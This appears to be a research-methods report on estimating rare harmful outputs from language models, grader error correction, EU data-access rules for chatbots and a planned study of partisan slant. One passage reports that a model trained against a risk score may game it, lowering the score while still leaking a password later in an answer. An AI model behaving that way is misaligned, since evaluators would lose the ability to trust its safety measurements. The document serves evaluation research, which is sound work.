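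In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) redistribute sampling effort while the model is still writing. Their software pauses a set of unfinished answers, copies those that seem to be heading toward a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights so that they still add up to 1. The estimate is correct on average even if the software predicts failures poorly, though poor predictions make it less precise. The method applies to one prompt at a time.

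### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be in a set too large to test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behavior. This probability is informative even if no tested prompt has produced a failure, because it distinguishes a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers on average from one that fails once in a billion.

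One forecasting method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and uses the ten highest scores in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives the forecast.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

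Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword also produced accurate forecasts.

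The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and that the sample includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear after release, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all 11 models.

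Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial tests, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password later in its answer, so an evaluator should check the model with measures not used in training.

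Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of a specific harmful sentence, and predicted the worst case among unseen prompts well. But their prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they divided these prompts at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the forecast set. That made the task easier than predicting the worst case on new subjects.

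### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these methods need a grader to recognize failures, and even a very accurate grader can be useless when the failure is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it doesn't flag. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. The table shows the results for a million answers.

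| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 90 | 10 |
| Behavior absent | 1,000 | 998,900 |

The grader flags 1,090 answers, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct. The false flags also make models harder to compare. If a new model halved the true rate, the number of flags would fall by only 4%.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

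true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000. But the correction works only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. With an assumed specificity of 99.91%, the corrected rate would double, and with 99.89% it would be slightly below zero. Even if the evaluator estimated the specificity from 100,000 answers that people had confirmed were harmless, its standard error would be 0.01 percentage points, enough to make the corrected rate's standard error as large as the rate itself.

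Real checks are usually much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a grader's specificity at 96.8% from 94 negative examples. With that specificity, correcting any flagged rate below 3.2% for grader error would give a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero.

Checking the flagged answers directly works better than estimating the specificity and takes far fewer human labels. If people review a random 300 of the 1,090 flagged answers, they will find about 25 real cases, which implies about 90 in the full million, with a standard error of about 15 from checking only a sample. The review removes false alarms except where reviewers make mistakes. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three people was more accurate than a single reviewer.

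Checking only the flagged answers would leave out the cases that the grader missed. The automated judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one data set it flagged nothing, so there were no flags to put into the correction formula. People therefore need to check unflagged answers too, but in the example a random 1,000 of these would almost certainly contain none of the ten missed cases. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 would still allow up to 3,000 missed cases per million.

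The evaluator can instead oversample unflagged answers that the grader rated borderline or that a second grader flagged, check a smaller random share of the rest, and weight the results as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another way to combine human and grader labels, which takes the rate in a human-checked sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full data and in that sample. For a rare behavior, the human-checked sample needs the same oversampling, or it will probably contain no cases.

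Grader errors also affect counts of prompts that fail at least once. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt with 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one flag. False alarms could therefore have inflated the 74% figure for Llama in the study by Angell and colleagues. Unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers, though, false alarms probably do not explain most of that figure, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 18% of the requests to another model, Olmo 3.

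## What can outside evaluators sample without the developer's data?

An evaluator needs a large pool of real conversations to oversample risky ones, and usually only the developer has such a pool. Outsiders can query the API, automate accounts in the chat product or recruit users who share the outputs they receive. In the European Union, some researchers may soon be able to request the developer's records.

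### What each kind of access can show

| Access | Claims it can support | Main cost | Legal and privacy limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | How a named model responds to a controlled input | A fee per answer | The provider's usage rules |
| Automated chat accounts | What the product tells a new user, and how that changes | Subscriptions, slow collection, software upkeep | Terms that forbid automation, bot detection |
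| Browser extension | What consenting users receive, and the effect of their memory | Recruiting and paying people | Consent, sensitive answers, terms that forbid automation |
| Donated exports | What donors asked and were told in the past | Payment, cleaning and labeling | Details about people who never consented |
| Developer logs | How often a behavior occurs across the traffic in the logs | Months of legal and administrative work | Privacy law, secure handling, the developer's cooperation |

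Automated accounts need constant maintenance. Jennifer Wang and colleagues used 11 paid accounts across three companies and paused for two hours whenever a site limited their requests. At their pace of 150 questions every three hours, collecting 16,000 answers would take more than 13 days. They released their software, which saves the next team some work, but a website redesign can break such tools.

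An extension that sends prompts from a volunteer's account also automates use of the product, so the volunteer could lose the account if the company enforces its terms. The consent form should mention that risk. Donated exports avoid the problem because people download their own past chats. But each message in an export usually has only one answer, so the evaluator cannot separate personalization from chance.

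### Does European law cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first chatbot in that group. The duties begin in January 2027, so these rules do not yet oblige OpenAI to give researchers data.

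Article 40(12) of the DSA lets independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, get publicly accessible data. Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers at research organizations request internal data through a national regulator. Both provisions require the research to address systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, so a study of US voters would not qualify by itself.

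Public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network, because most conversations are private. Internal data could reveal far more. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for accessing it, lists examples including individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests. Records of A/B tests could show which accounts received an experimental version of ChatGPT, which outsiders can only infer.

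It is unclear how much of ChatGPT is covered by its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but nobody has tested this. If researchers could get only the turns that used web search, their sampling frame would probably contain many questions about news and few about users' marriages. An update that made ChatGPT search more often would also change the frame, even if people asked the same questions.

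The DSA also requires a recommendation option that does not use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling and that letting users switch it off could satisfy the rule. If regulators agree, evaluators in the EU could rely on having a memory-off setting for comparison.

Getting internal data has been slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application site opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of seven criteria. It did not accept their proof that they were university researchers because the documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and its privacy and security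 officers from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. That would make it one of the first organizations to obtain access.

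### What researchers could get from Meta and TikTok

Social media companies have had to provide public data for longer, and their record suggests what could go wrong with chatbots. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one invented account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 recommended posts and compared them with the data Meta and TikTok make available to researchers.

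Researchers could reach about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts. For the posts they could reach, the research tools supplied 42% of Instagram's data fields and 17% of TikTok's. The 50% figure for Instagram dates from when Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. The percentages for data fields are also rough, because the Instagram figure comes from a single post and the TikTok figure from a 2023 comparison.

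Researchers cannot recover deleted posts by lowering the thresholds. By March 4, 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts had gone offline, which accounts for most of the missing quarter. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of others. These rates imply that political posts made up about 10% of the posts shown to the account but only 7% of those still online. Chatbot logs could have the same bias if users delete embarrassing conversations, or the developer removes harmful ones, before researchers draw a sample.

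### Privacy objections and outside audits

Bekavac and Mayer propose letting researchers collect public data themselves, perhaps from registered accounts so that platforms can tell their bots from others. In a decision against X, the European Commission confirmed that platforms cannot use contracts to ban researchers from scraping public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give a nonprofit quota-free access to the platform's public data ahead of Hungary's elections, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report. Neither decision settles whether a researcher may automate a ChatGPT account, because an answer written for one account may not count as public data.

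Developers' main objection to sharing logs is privacy. Sheahan and Carroll, writing for OpenAI, state that labs usually cannot share real conversations with outsiders because the conversations are private. TikTok made a related argument after the European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that it and Meta had given researchers too little access. According to Slaughter and May, TikTok said that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Meta denied any breach.

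Privacy is a serious concern because someone who tells a chatbot about an illness does not expect a researcher to read the conversation. But this is a better reason to control access than to refuse it. Under the delegated regulation, a regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment without receiving copies of the data. An evaluator who needs only a rate could run a grader there and take out only the counts. Commercial concerns can change how a company provides access but are not automatic grounds for refusal.

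Outside audits are another option. The DSA will require a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT, but Olaizola Rosenblat points out that OpenAI will choose the auditor. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public collections of chats shared with users' consent against private traffic, as they did with WildChat, and support newer collections that include tool use. This would keep users' conversations private, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's comparison.

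### Monitoring the 2026 midterms

According to Tameez, survey estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Several groups nevertheless monitored chatbots' answers to voters before the 2026 midterms.

MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project led by MIT researchers. Chara Podimata, one of its leaders, said relatively little is known about how the political information AI gives varies with users' demographics, politics and location. Podimata also worked on the *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which followed models' answers through that campaign and tested how they changed when the prompt described the person asking. Fortune (2025) reported that the study collected 16 million responses and that Podimata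 thinks researchers should run such studies for every future election.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a smaller study, examined the accuracy and sources of chatbots' answers and how the answers differed between languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which published the study, reports that it used 2,400 answers, 400 from each model, to questions tailored to ten states. If a tenth of one model's answers were wrong, 400 independent answers would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the states had equal shares, each model would have about 40 answers per state, and the margin for one model in one state would be about 9 points.

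The Princeton team, which tested ChatGPT in users' own accounts, criticized election audits that query the API instead of the product voters use, naming the LLM Election Observatory as an example. This is a strong objection to claims about what voters saw, but it matters less for detecting change. Software can send thousands of identical questions through an API every day for months, while the Princeton audit lasted four days. A monitoring project could run the API test daily and repeat it in users' accounts when the API answers shift. It would also need some scheduled tests there to catch changes that affect only the chat product.

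### A plan for measuring partisan slant

Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT slants political answers toward each user's own party. It recruits 400 US users and gives each person 10 questions from a pool of 200, with each question going to 20 people. For each person, ChatGPT answers each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, for a total of 16,000 answers.

**Estimand.** The main quantity is the average shift toward the user's own side:

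Δ = E_user E_prompt [s × (Y_on − Y_off)]

Y_on and Y_off are the expected scores with memory on and off. Scores use the Princeton audit's scale, from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). The sign s is +1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. The target population is US adults who use ChatGPT and support either party, each weighted equally.

Independents contribute only to a second estimand, the average score with memory on. This average is less certain than Δ because it depends on what the judges consider neutral. If a judge scores every answer 0.2 points too far toward the Democratic side, the average moves by 0.2 points but Δ does not change.

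The evaluators recruit 160 Democrats, 160 Republicans and 80 independents from a survey panel, with equal numbers of heavy and light users in each group. If heavy users make up a fifth of the target population, each heavy user gets a weight of 0.4 and each light user a weight of 1.6. That share should come from a random-sample survey.

The 200 questions come from donated histories and public logs. Each keeps its original wording and concerns a different issue. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists how to register and where to vote among the things voters ask chatbots about, but the pool excludes these questions because they have correct answers and belong in a separate accuracy test.

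The extension switches temporary chats between ChatGPT's "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" settings, so Δ includes the effects of custom instructions and plugins as well as memory. It collects the four answers to each question within minutes, in random order, so news and product updates affect both settings about equally. It sends two questions a day for five days, because sending all 40 messages at once could use up a free account's allowance and trigger a switch to another model. Evaluators also send the full pool of questions to two new accounts and the API over the same days, to detect product changes and see how an API-only study would have differed.

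The team registers its analysis in advance. Two AI judges score the answers blind, as in the Princeton audit, and people from both parties score a random sample of 400 answers to check the judges' scores. For each person and question, the team subtracts the average memory-off score from the average memory-on score, reversing the sign for Democrats. It then takes the weighted mean of these differences and calculates the confidence interval by resampling users and questions rather than individual answers.

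To plan for precision, suppose the shift has a variance of 0.04 between users, 0.02 between questions and 0.08 between particular pairings of the two. Suppose also that the run variance of one answer is 0.32. With two answers per setting, chance adds 0.32/2 + 0.32/2 = 0.32 to each difference, so pairings and chance together contribute 0.40. After weighting, the 320 partisans provide about as much information as 235 people with equal weights:

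standard error ≈ √(0.04/235 + 0.02/200 + 0.40/2,350) ≈ 0.021 points

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.06 points, which is smaller than Princeton's estimate of about 0.08. If everyone received the same 10 questions, the standard error would be 0.048, and the study would probably miss a shift of 0.08. Even with all 200 questions, the team could not reliably tell whether one party's shift was larger unless the shifts differed by about 0.10 points.

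**Expected weak points.** The study would miss people who refuse to take part. It would also miss those who use only the phone app, because the extension runs on desktop computers. Each question starts a new chat, so the study would not capture slant that builds up when someone argues with the chatbot. The judges may also overlook slant that comes from what an answer leaves out. Tameez reports that the partisan differences in the Princeton audit seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, with no substantial differences in tone or sources. The human raters should therefore look for missing arguments as well as loaded words.

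### What the team should disclose

| Disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Subscription plan, displayed model name, settings and time for each answer | To repeat the study or trace a change to an update |
| Numbers invited, enrolled and finished in each group | To judge how much refusals and dropouts could matter |
| Source of the questions, and all weights | To recalculate the result for another population |
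| Differences between repeated answers in each setting | To compare the effect with the noise floor |
| Judges' versions and instructions, and their agreement with people | To assess errors in scoring |
| Amount of text participants hid in each setting | To see whether hiding text could have changed Δ |
| Funding, and what OpenAI knew beforehand | To consider whether the company could have treated the accounts differently |
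| Results of every registered analysis, and any changes to the plan | To spot selective reporting |

The team should publish every score but release an answer's text only with the participant's permission, because a job, a town and an illness can together identify someone even after software removes the name. Other researchers need the 200 questions to check the work, but a developer could train a later model on them. The team could therefore publish 100 and keep the other 100 for the next election, giving independent reviewers access to all 200.
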